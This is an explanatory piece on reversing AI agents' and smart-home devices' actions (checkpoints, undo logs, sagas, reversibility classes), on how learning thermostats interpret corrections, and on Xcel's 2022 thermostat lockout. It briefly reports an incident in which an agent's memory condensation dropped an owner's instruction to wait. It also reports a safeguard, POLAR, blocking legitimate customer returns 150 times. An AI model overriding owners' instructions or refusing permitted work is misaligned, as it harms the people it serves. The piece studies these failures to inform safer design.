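An email agent that stops itself after 50 deletions has still deleted 50 emails. Its owner can restore them from a trash folder, unless the agent has emptied that too. If the agent also sent an email that a client has read, the owner can't undo that.

### The agent's records and the world

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) describe an agent's state at time *t* as a pair, (E_t, W_t). The *epistemic state* E is the agent's record of the task, including its instructions, what it has read and what it has concluded. The *world state* W is everything its actions have changed outside that record, such as files, bookings and sent messages. Software can always restore E by deleting the newer part of the record, but it can restore W only to the extent that the actions can be reversed.

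Restoring an agent's record without undoing its actions, or vice versa, can cause new mistakes. Suppose an agent orders groceries at 6:03 p.m. and then crashes, and the software restores the record it saved at 6:00. That record shows no order, so the agent may place a second one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that keeps a list of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what an agent may retry after such a restoration. Conversely, if the owner phones the shop to cancel the order, the agent's record still shows groceries on the way, so the agent won't buy any more.

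### How far an action can be reversed

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave it unchanged. (Programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, such as setting a thermostat to 19 degrees.) *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and can delete it again. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when an agent buys a ticket and can cancel it for a fee. *Irreversible* actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be remedied with reasonable effort or expense.

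The *reversibility ratio* of a task T is the share of the available tools that belong to the idempotent and reversible classes:

ρ(T) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / (all tools available for T)

Zhai and colleagues use the ratio ρ to predict how hard it will be to change course partway through a task. They state that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* that are difficult or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9, but it could still make 40 payments in a night. Giving it more reading tools would raise the ratio without making any payment easier to recover.

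Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, which correspond roughly to the other four.

| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | Reading a file |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | R2, compensable | Booking a ticket with a known cancellation fee |
| No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Making a change that only an outside administrator can reverse |
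| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file |

R1 applies only if the software saved the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

The two schemes disagree most about messages. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but it is useless if the agent has sent a client list to a competitor. R4 is therefore the safer label when an agent can't tell these cases apart.

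Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. By their draft labels, 333 of the tools change nothing. Among the other 203 tools, 115 make irreversible changes and only 31 make changes that are fully restorable.

Even the count of 31 restorable tools may be too high. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only two of the 148 tools that received a rating were rated restorable. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67 and lower for six. This review can't establish which ratings are right, but it shows how much they depend on assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

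### Going back to a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the state at one moment. The software saves one before each step. If something goes wrong, it replaces the current state with an earlier checkpoint, and the agent continues from there.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentRewind, which saves an agent's record and the files in its working folder together as a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and the record to that checkpoint and adds the note, so that the agent is less likely to repeat its mistake.

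The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from its current state, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The researchers also continued 50 stuck runs in both ways from the same point. Rewinding rescued 15 of them, compared with four for carrying on.

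One of the tasks shows why an exact copy matters. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It chose a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote the six with valid images. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another started over 26 times, which restored the original files but discarded the finished library repairs each time, and no attempt met every requirement. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing, restoring the six files and keeping the repairs. The agent then finished the task.

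The tests also support restoring both the agent's record and the files. Success was 62.2% with no rewinding. Rewinding only the record lowered it to 43.9%, probably because the record no longer matched the files the agent was working on. Rewinding only the files gave 65.9%.

These results show that an agent can recover from its own errors, which is different from a person undoing what an agent did. The agent decided when to rewind, and after each attempt an automatic checker reported which requirement the agent had failed. An agent that misfiles mail overnight gets no such feedback. AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder, so it can't reverse a network request or anything an outside service did in response.

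*ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies less on the agent noticing its own mistakes. A second model reviews the run at intervals and can order a rollback. To keep as much good work as possible, it looks for the latest checkpoint before the problem arose. The system also separates lessons from claims about the present. After a rollback, the agent's notes may say that a certain key opens a cupboard, but not that the agent is holding the key, because the rollback has put it back. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks.

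### Replaying a log backwards

An *undo log* records individual changes instead of copying the whole state. Before each action, the software writes down the old value or the command that would reverse the action. To undo a series of actions, it works through the entries from newest to oldest.

When two actions affect the same thing, the software should undo the later one first. Suppose a program lowers the heating from 21 degrees to 19 and later from 19 to 17. Undoing the second change first sets the heating to 19 and then 21, which is correct. Undoing the first change first sets it to 21 and then 19, which leaves the house two degrees too cold. *Revisable by Design* gives pseudocode that undoes actions in the order they were taken, so it would make this mistake. In the paper's tests, the method reversed fewer than one action per run on average, so the order can rarely have mattered there.

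STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, uses a log of this kind. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that STRATUS makes repairs in small batches, while an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. STRATUS then keeps or reverses each batch based on a severity score. That suits a crashed server, but a household would need a score that counted a cold bedroom as a fault. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rollback of agents' actions among practices for making agent applications reliable. It adds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study of agent applications in production.

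*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that brings rollback to connected homes. It treats a *routine*, a list of commands such as closing the window and then turning on the air conditioning, as all-or-nothing. If a device fails partway through, SafeHome cancels the routine and restores the devices it has already changed. Owners can mark commands as "must" or "best-effort", so that a routine for leaving the house still locks the door when a lamp doesn't respond. Some commands have physical effects that can't be undone. If SafeHome cancels a routine that has been running the sprinklers, it can turn them off, but it can't remove the water already on the lawn.

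The researchers tested SafeHome in emulated homes and an emulated factory, using routines based partly on two years of records from three real households. In one scenario, four family members started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. SafeHome's most flexible mode lets routines overlap but guarantees that the devices end up as if the routines had run one at a time. Its typical delay was at most 23% longer than with ordinary execution, which offers no such guarantee. When a quarter of the devices failed at random, this mode cancelled more routines than the stricter modes but reversed the smallest share of their commands.

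SafeHome can undo a routine only until it finishes. After that, SafeHome keeps each device's latest state and removes the routine's entries from its table. If a routine runs as programmed and leaves the hallway dark, someone who comes home afterward can't use SafeHome to undo it.

### Offsetting what can't be reversed

In the 1980s, database designers worked out how to handle actions that have no exact inverse. A long transaction could tie up part of a database and delay many shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, called a *saga*. Designers pair each transaction with a compensating one, C₁ to Cₙ. If T₄ fails, the database runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order.

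The drawback is that other people can see and act on each part as soon as it finishes. If T₁ reserves the last seat on a train, another customer may give up and drive before C₁ releases it.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to groups of AI agents. If agents book a hotel and a train and then fail to get a flight, SagaLLM cancels the other two bookings. It logs each action's inputs and outputs, the agent's reasons and the compensating action. It also keeps a graph of which actions depend on which, to determine what else to cancel. If the hotel charges a cancellation fee, cancelling does not fully restore the original state, although Chang and Geng describe the outcome as either a completed plan or a return to that state.

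A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but people often object when every step has succeeded, because they didn't want the result. Zhai and colleagues study a closer case, in which a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, returns to the point just before it, and reverses or offsets everything after that point. The agent then makes a new plan. The method doesn't check reversible actions for conflicts, so if a user objected only to dimmed lights, it would reverse nothing and leave the lights to the new plan.

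The test consisted of 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, using simulated tools for jobs such as planning an event. In each run, a new instruction contradicted something the agent had already done. A language model then scored the result from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Average quality | Completed actions wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow it from now on, without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
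| Undo back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start over | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Undoing back to the conflict worked about as well as starting over and wasted far less. But in these tests, getting the objection to the agent mattered more than the agent's ability to reverse its work. Nearly three quarters of this method's improvement over ignoring the user came from following the new instruction, and the rest came from undoing earlier actions.

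Before an agent takes an action, POLAR looks for a way to undo it. For each tool, a person writes down which other tool reverses it and how completely. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these notes for a series of actions that would reverse it and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a cancellation with a small loss scores 0.855, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80.

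Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six language models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it raised four of the six models' scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, it often did harm. One model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times. A return may be hard to reverse, but it is what a customer who wants to send something back is asking for.

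The airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo things. In a separate test, POLAR could accept only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so it blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR also never carries out the reversals it finds, so the tests can't show whether those reversals would work.

### An evening routine, undone

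Suppose a home agent misreads an email and expects a parcel today that is due tomorrow. At 6:00 p.m. it dims the lights and lowers the heating from 21 degrees to 19. At 6:02 it unlocks the front door for the courier. It then orders $60 of groceries and messages the neighbour: "The front door is open for a delivery. Could you keep an eye on it?" The owner comes downstairs at 6:22 and wants none of this.

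| Step | Class in *Revisable by Design* | Class in *Can You Undo It?* | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | Reversible | R3 | Restore the old brightness | Nothing important |
| Lower the heating | Reversible | R3 | Set 21 degrees again | A cooler room for a while, and the gas to reheat it |
| Unlock the door | Reversible | R3 | Lock it | 20 minutes with the door unlocked |
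| Order groceries | Compensable | R2 | Cancel the order | A $5 cancellation fee |
| Message the neighbour | Compensable | R4 | Send a correction | The neighbour has read that the door was open |

Three of the five tools are reversible, so the reversibility ratio is 0.6. But unlocking the door, which has an exact inverse, could easily be the most harmful step. The agent can lock the door again, but anyone could have walked in during the 20 minutes it was unlocked, and locking it might even shut them inside. The gas is less of a loss, because the lower setting probably saved at least as much as the reheating uses.

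The R3 labels come from reading Waghmare and Sufi's definition literally. It includes every change to access or physical state, so a dimmed lamp gets the same label as an unlocked door. They wrote the definition for software tools, and they acknowledge that R3 includes both changes that need human help and whole categories of change, such as changes to access.

Undoing the steps in strict reverse order means sending the correction, cancelling the groceries, locking the door, and then restoring the heating and the lights. This is a sensible default when the software doesn't know which steps depend on which, but here the neighbour would read that the door is locked before it is. If the shop took ten minutes to confirm the cancellation, the door would also stay unlocked for those ten minutes. A person would lock the door first, and an agent could do the same if its log recorded which steps do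 more harm the longer they last.

### Where undo fails

If the owner had found out at 10 p.m. instead, the groceries would have been in the kitchen and the door would have been unlocked for four hours. A delay can therefore move an action from one class to another. An order may be free to cancel for ten minutes, cost $5 for the next hour and be impossible to cancel once the van has left. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has an optional field for such time limits, but neither set of classes changes automatically as time passes. (An earlier section covers how long people take to notice.)

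Later actions can also depend on the one somebody wants to undo. SagaLLM's graph can trace these links between the agents' own actions, but not links to other people's actions. For example, if the neighbour cancelled a dinner to watch the door, no log in the owner's house records it.

Other people's later changes can make an agent's edit hard to undo, even when the software has a perfect copy of the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit to represent another person's work, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work every time. Merging the versions kept that work if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

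The same problem arose in Git, a program that tracks versions of software. After an agent saved a version and a colleague saved another, the standard command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's and left the agent's. In a database test, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. This returned the database to its original state, so the deletion would have passed a check that only compared the two states.

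When SafeHome undoes a routine, it checks whether another routine has used the same device since, and if so, leaves the device as the later routine set it. But SafeHome works out each device's state from its own table, so this rule wouldn't protect a change somebody made by hand, such as turning up the lights at the wall switch.

An action that nobody logged may be impossible to undo. A log entry that reads "ran setup.py" doesn't list the files that the program changed. A checkpoint avoids this problem within the folder it covers, because it compares the files themselves, but it can't restore something that was never saved. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in plain boxes, but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored it in an editor with formatting. An agent that tidies up browser tabs could therefore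 destroy a half-written letter, and its log would show only that it closed a tab.

### The rarest capability

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to always-on agents and found that only 27 included any form of rollback, the rarest of the ten capabilities they tracked. Retrieving stored information came up in 269 works and writing it in 200. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, and it predates AgentRewind and several of the other systems described here.

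The 27 also combine three different abilities: correcting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues expect the last to be the rarest. They explain that it is hard to add later because, to reverse the effects of bad information, the agent must have recorded which information led to each action when it took that action. If an agent stored the wrong bank details for a landlord in March and nobody noticed until June, its owner would need that record to find every payment that used them.

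Benchmarks give developers little reason to build ways to undo an agent's actions. Ding and colleagues point out that AppWorld and τ-bench, two widely used tests of agents that act through software tools, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. Zhuang and colleagues reward an agent for finishing each of their 82 tasks, whether or not it uses rollback. Waghmare and Sufi propose checking both that the unwanted change is gone and that other people's later work is still there. Their own tests check both, but only on small files and databases they prepared themselves, with one change at a time.

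## Whether a correction changes what the system does next

If an email agent files an electricity bill under newsletters and its owner moves it back to the inbox, next month's bill may still end up under newsletters. Even an agent that learns from corrections may not be able to tell from the move whether the owner wants all bills in the inbox or only this one because it is due tomorrow.

### What turning up the heat can mean

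Suppose someone turns the heating up from 19 degrees to 21 one evening. They may be cold today, dislike the schedule, have a guest or be testing a new thermostat. The thermostat records the same time and temperature in all four cases, but only the person who dislikes the schedule wants it to change.

*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, gives several possible explanations for why someone overrides an automated heating system. The system may have predicted the person's needs badly. The person may also be looking after somebody vulnerable, saving money, carrying out a compromise with the rest of the household, or taking back control from automation they don't understand. The review doesn't estimate how common each explanation is. It also points out that a complaint about the temperature doesn't identify the cause,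 which could be a sensor, a prediction or the building itself. If a room is cold because a window leaks, a thermostat that learns a higher target from the correction will use more heat every evening, and the window will still leak.

### How much one override reveals

Repetition helps separate some of these explanations. In an invented example, a thermostat compares two of them. If "exception today" is correct, the schedule suits the household, and the probability that someone overrides it on a given day because something unusual has happened is 0.1. If "wrong schedule" is correct, the daily probability of an override is 0.6. The thermostat initially assigns 80% to "exception today" and 20% to "wrong schedule", so the odds that the schedule is wrong are 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each day with an override multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

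| Days in a row with an override | Odds that the schedule is wrong | Probability that the schedule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 54 to 1 | 98% |

A day without an override multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, so one such day after the first override lowers the probability from 60% to 40%. This update is reasonable only if somebody was home and able to object.

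Whether to change the schedule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If making an unwanted change is five times as bad as failing to make a wanted one, the thermostat should change the schedule only when the odds that the change is wanted exceed 5 to 1. In that case, it would wait for the second override.

The calculation assumes that days are independent under each hypothesis, so an override on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. Guests break this assumption because they often stay for several days. Suppose the thermostat's model also includes a 5% chance that a guest is staying, with a 0.9 probability of an override each day, and splits the other 95% in the same 4 to 1 ratio as before. After three overrides, "wrong schedule" has a probability of 52% and "guest" 47%. After a fourth, "guest" is more likely. Without the guest hypothesis, the model would by then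 give "wrong schedule" a probability close to 100%.

### A pregnant guest and a learning thermostat

The Nest, a thermostat released in 2011, builds a schedule from people's adjustments. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, ten of which also kept diaries for three weeks. One early owner's pregnant daughter disliked hot weather, so the family lowered the temperature while she was visiting. The Nest made the change part of the daily schedule. The owner had been happy with the thermostat in February, but by August he was considering removing it. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said.

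Another participant had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant" because it didn't keep the temperature they had set for the evening. The same device could learn too much from a temporary change and drop a deliberate one too soon.

Many participants checked the Nest thermostat's schedule and deleted settings they didn't want. One man entered the schedule manually to keep the Nest from learning his family's habits. Another erased the whole schedule after a week of playing with the dial, then made no more than three changes a day so that the Nest would have less to memorise. He later found that it had stopped learning after he deleted some temporary changes, and he thought this was probably his fault.

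Some people gave up on particular features, and one household abandoned the Nest entirely. One man was working at home when the Nest classed the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He turned off the automatic away setting, but still walked past the sensor every hour for the next six hours to make sure it registered him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he left the setting off.

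Yang and Newman write that more than half the participants thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough. But they name nine people who thought so and eight who thought the learning worked badly, which is closer to an even split. Almost all the main users were men, and most participants were affluent and good with technology, so other households might have had more trouble.

Yang and Newman argue that better sensors wouldn't solve the problem because the device will never be able to detect some reasons for a change. They propose *exception flagging*, in which the system learns from every adjustment except those that people mark as exceptions. This would be easy to program, but people don't always know at the time that a change is exceptional. It may be clearer a week later, when they have less reason to think about the thermostat.

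### Whether later versions learned better

The manufacturer redesigned the learning software in 2014 and tested it against the old version. According to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the new version uses each adjustment to learn what temperature a person wants at that time on that day of the week. It also takes into account whether anyone is home, and treats a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction. But people may leave the temperature alone even when they are uncomfortable. One of Yang and Newman's participants had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the temperature.

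Nest told everyone in the trial that they were getting the new version but gave half of them the old one. Over six weeks, people with the new version adjusted the temperature an average of 30.7 times, 8% less than the 33.3 times for the others, and edited their schedules 31% less often. This suggests that the new version fitted people's habits somewhat better, although they still adjusted the temperature about five times a week. Nest doesn't report how many people took part or how uncertain the differences are.

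The trial's comparison group mattered because 36% of survey respondents who had unknowingly kept the old version said they preferred the new one. Among respondents who actually had the new version, the figure was 46%.

People may also make fewer corrections because they have stopped checking. For *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) revisited nine of the original households 12 to 21 months after they installed their Nests. The schedules had become static, and many people hadn't looked at them for six months or more. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households found that the thermostat wasn't working as they had believed. One couple's Nest had cooled the house over a weekend while they were away.

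More recent work still relies on override counts. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) describes a controller that learns from occupants' feedback. The controller kept occupied rooms in the preferred range with few overrides, and did reasonably well without information about who was home. The follow-up interviews with Nest owners suggest that studies should also ask people about their settings, in addition to counting corrections.

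### Learning from a push

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem with corrections that people make by hand. Robot arms traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. An arm might give way, but it returned to its original plan when the person let go, so the person had to push it again. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues programmed an arm to treat a push as evidence that its objective was wrong.

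Their arm rated possible paths by features such as height above a table, with a weight for each feature. After a push, it compared the path the person seemed to want with the one it had planned. If higher ratings are better, the update is

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path).

Pushing the robot arm towards the table would lower its path for the rest of the task. In a small user study, people spent less time and effort correcting this arm than one that only gave way when pushed.

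With this update, the robot could also learn things that nobody intended. A person pushing the arm down might accidentally tilt the cup it was holding, and the robot would learn to prefer a tilted cup. In 2018 the same researchers proposed updating only one feature after each push, which reduces unintended learning but takes longer when a person wants to change two things. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate how well any of its features explained a push, and learn less when none did.

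That last idea would have helped the family with the pregnant guest. The original Nest had no way to represent a visitor, so it attributed the change to the time of day, which it could represent. A more cautious learner would have obeyed the new setting and left the schedule alone. (A later section covers learners that come to avoid or seek interruption.)

### Giving a correction its scope

The *scope* of a correction is the set of future situations where it should apply. A person could state the scope in a sentence, such as "only while my daughter is here", but a headless system has no conversation where they can say it. The system has to get the scope from how long the correction lasts, how often the person repeats it, their answer to a later question, or a rule they can edit.

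To compare these, suppose a household's heating is set to 21 degrees every evening. In one case, a guest who prefers 19 stays from Friday to Sunday. In the other, the household decides on a Monday to switch to 19 from now on. The question in the third row is whether to apply the change every evening.

| How the system sets the scope | Work for a three-night guest | Work for a permanent change |
|---|---|---|
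| Each change lasts until morning | Three changes | One change every evening, indefinitely |
| Two similar changes alter the schedule | Two changes, then four to restore 21 | Four changes |
| The system asks after two similar changes | Three changes and a "no" | Two changes and a "yes" |
| The person edits the schedule | One edit on Friday and one on Monday | One edit |

The second row follows Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, which covers older Nest models. After the first week, these models learn only from at least two similar changes. Changes on a Monday and Tuesday alter all five weekdays, while changes on two Mondays in a row alter only Mondays. Changes on a Friday and Saturday alter all seven days, so a weekend guest who turns the heating down on both days can lower it for the whole week. Turning it back up on Monday and Tuesday restores only the weekdays, and the household has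 to make two more changes the following weekend. Requiring repetition prevents the device from learning from a single accident, but the person has to put up with the wrong setting at least twice.

A time limit is easier to understand, though people may not use it as the designer expects. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) gave 30 British households one of three thermostats for four weeks, with simulated energy prices that changed every half hour. Two of the designs learned how warm people wanted their homes at different prices. Each also had a "boost" button, meant for exceptions such as an unusually cold morning, that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat learned. But some people pressed it because energy was cheap, so the thermostat did not learn from those choices how price affected the warmth they wanted. The button could only add heat,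 so it would not have helped a guest who was too hot.

In one of the learning designs, a new temperature lasted an hour and also updated the thermostat's model. The heating then went to whatever temperature the updated model chose for the current price, though most users thought it would return to the previous setting. The other learning design treated each button press as uncertain evidence, so people sometimes had to press several times to move the target by half a degree. These findings come mainly from interviews with 26 of the households, and the researchers found no significant differences in how people used the three designs.

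A system can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people later. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a newer model that can apply learned changes automatically, suggest them for approval or make none. But suggestions arrive as phone notifications, which people may miss or ignore. The thermostat also displays a message when it is learning from an adjustment, which the original Nest didn't do.

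A 2014 trial shows that people will answer such questions if there are few of them. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, used sensors to track when people were home, then emailed 13 households a choice of schedules that they could activate with one click. Eight adopted one. The households that received suggestions saved 12.4% more energy than a group using the Nest thermostat's automatic learning and 4.7% more than a group that programmed the Nest by hand. But the suggestions were based on when people were home rather than on their corrections, so the trial doesn't show how much of the savings came from asking.

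When a correction is written as an editable rule, people can see when it will apply. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (Hoffner and Kaufman, 2024) gives the example of a rule that keeps Joe's room between 21 and 23 degrees on summer mornings when Joe is home. The system it describes records manual overrides, looks for patterns in residents' behaviour and recommends new rules, which an administrator checks against the existing ones. However, somebody has to read and maintain the rules, and the administrator may not be the resident who wants the temperature changed.

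Writing rules is also difficult for many people. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming in smart homes* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn speech and gestures into rules. One person pointed at a lamp and said, "Turn on this light at this time every day". The words "every day" set the rule's scope, which flicking the switch couldn't have done. The system produced a feasible rule that matched the person's intention 91.7% of the time, so it failed about one time in twelve. It also needs a way to detect speech and gestures, which a program with no user interface lacks.

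### How a correction gets lost

Even if a system learns the right lesson, a different part of it may control the outcome. On older Nest models, the energy-saving temperature for an empty house overrides the schedule. If the person with a fever turns the heating back up, the thermostat may learn to schedule a warmer afternoon. But the house will get cold again the next time the sensor misses someone lying still, because the mistake was about whether anyone was home.

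Another process can change a setting that someone has taught the device. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the automatic learning does not alter schedule changes that people make by hand. But Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a separate feature that adjusts the schedule over several weeks to use less energy. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A* cites results from Massachusetts in which heating targets fell by an average of 1.3°F over three weeks. People can reverse the change, but a shift of less than half a degree a week is easy to miss.

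A correction may also apply more narrowly than the person expects. The older Nests keep separate schedules for heating and cooling, so a correction to the heating in January doesn't carry over to the air conditioning in July. One couple in the follow-up interviews had two Nests and discovered that one of them had no schedule, even though its learning function was on.

Someone who resets a device or corrects it by hand to fix one mistake could also lose weeks of useful corrections. On the newer Nest thermostat, clearing the weekly schedule also erases the learned temperature preferences, and resetting what the thermostat has learned cannot be undone. In Alan and colleagues' learning designs, moving a slider to correct the model by hand cleared the history of earlier inputs.

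Software agents can lose corrections in less visible ways. Ding and colleagues explain that an agent that condenses its memory may delete the exact name or date a later action needs, while keeping a summary that seems accurate. An old summary can also override newer evidence if the agent's search ranks it higher. If an owner writes, "Don't archive anything from Oak Lane School until the trip on 12 June", the agent might condense this to "the owner cares about school messages", losing both the prohibition and its end date. In the OpenClaw incident, condensing the agent's memory removed the instruction to wait altogether.

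To prevent this, the software could store each correction as a separate record with its exact wording, scope, source and expiry date, and exclude those records from summarization. The agent would still have to find the right record before acting. For the school messages, a mail account rule that blocks archiving until 12 June would be safer, because it would work even if the agent had lost the instruction.

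## Who may refuse, and who can take that power away

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy, a US electricity and gas company, locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. They had joined AC Rewards, a Colorado programme that lets Xcel adjust customers' air conditioning when demand for electricity is high. In earlier events, they could override the adjustment.

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home when it was about 90°F (32°C) outside, but the thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79°F. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. This was the first event in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override.

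Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), higher than a target of 79°F would explain. Some air conditioners may not have kept up with the heat, or Xcel may have used a different method in those homes. Xcel Energy's 2019 *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* allow the company either to raise the target or to switch the air conditioner off and on, for example for 15 minutes at a time.

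### What the customers had agreed to

Customers received $100 for joining and $25 a year. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that customers had chosen to take part and agreed to give up some control. He said this was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but made the power supply more reliable. Talarico did not know that Xcel could lock the thermostat, and thought an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire.

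Customers could have found out about the exception, but it was easy to miss. Boston 25 News, citing the Denver station KUSA, reported that customers could opt out of events at any time except in rare system emergencies. The Minnesota terms, which may have differed from Colorado's, allow a "Mandatory Event" only after an official grid alert that the supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand.

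The Minnesota terms also limit the ordinary right to opt out. Xcel reviews how often each customer opts out and may remove those with "high opt-out rates", a phrase the terms don't define. Customers who received a free thermostat may have to pay for it, or for its removal, if they leave within two years.

On an August 2026 enrolment page covering Colorado, Xcel Energy promises that customers stay in "complete control" and can opt out of "any event, any time". If the company can still call mandatory events, that promise is false on the days when customers are most likely to want an override.

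There is a reasonable case for the lock, because overrides make power cuts more likely. In the Californian study of thermostats, overrides halved the savings. During a hot spell in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) warned that it might have to cut power to one area after another, for up to an hour each. A power cut also turns off air conditioners, along with fridges and medical equipment, and affects people who never joined a programme or received a payment.

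But the lock did not distinguish between healthy adults and people for whom 88°F is dangerous, at least in the accounts that Xcel and its customers gave. The company could have asked about medical needs at enrolment, or let people leave an emergency event if they gave up that year's $25. Either would weaken the programme a little but make consent more meaningful, since someone who agrees in April can't know how they will feel in a hot house in August.

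### People who never signed up

One account holder can accept the terms for a whole household, but everyone in the house has to live with the heat. The Minnesota terms require customers to "reasonably attempt to restrict access by others to the smart thermostat". That clause follows a ban on tampering and probably has the same purpose, but read literally, it still requires a customer to try to keep housemates from using the thermostat.

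The table shows which controls different people can typically reach in a home with wall controls and a phone app. The last row also covers email agents.

| Person | Ways to object | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Wall controls, the app, advance limits, leaving the service | Anything that a utility or manufacturer has locked |
| Other residents | Wall controls, asking the account holder | Alerts, history and schedules, unless the account holder shares the app |
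| Guests | Wall controls, if they can find them | Everything in the app |
| Tenants whose landlord runs the system | Wall controls, complaining to the landlord | The account, and any limits the landlord has set |
| Cleaners, nannies and carers | Asking the employer, perhaps at some risk to the job | Most settings, and often any record of what the devices have stored |
| Strangers, such as a passer-by on a doorbell camera or somebody who receives an agent's email | Complaining to the owner, if they can identify the owner | Every control |

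The people with the fewest controls are often those who know least about the system. *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes finer access rules for shared homes, found that existing platforms mostly gave a user either all the control or none. Some smart locks offered guests time-limited access, but each manufacturer had its own version, and it didn't extend to other devices.

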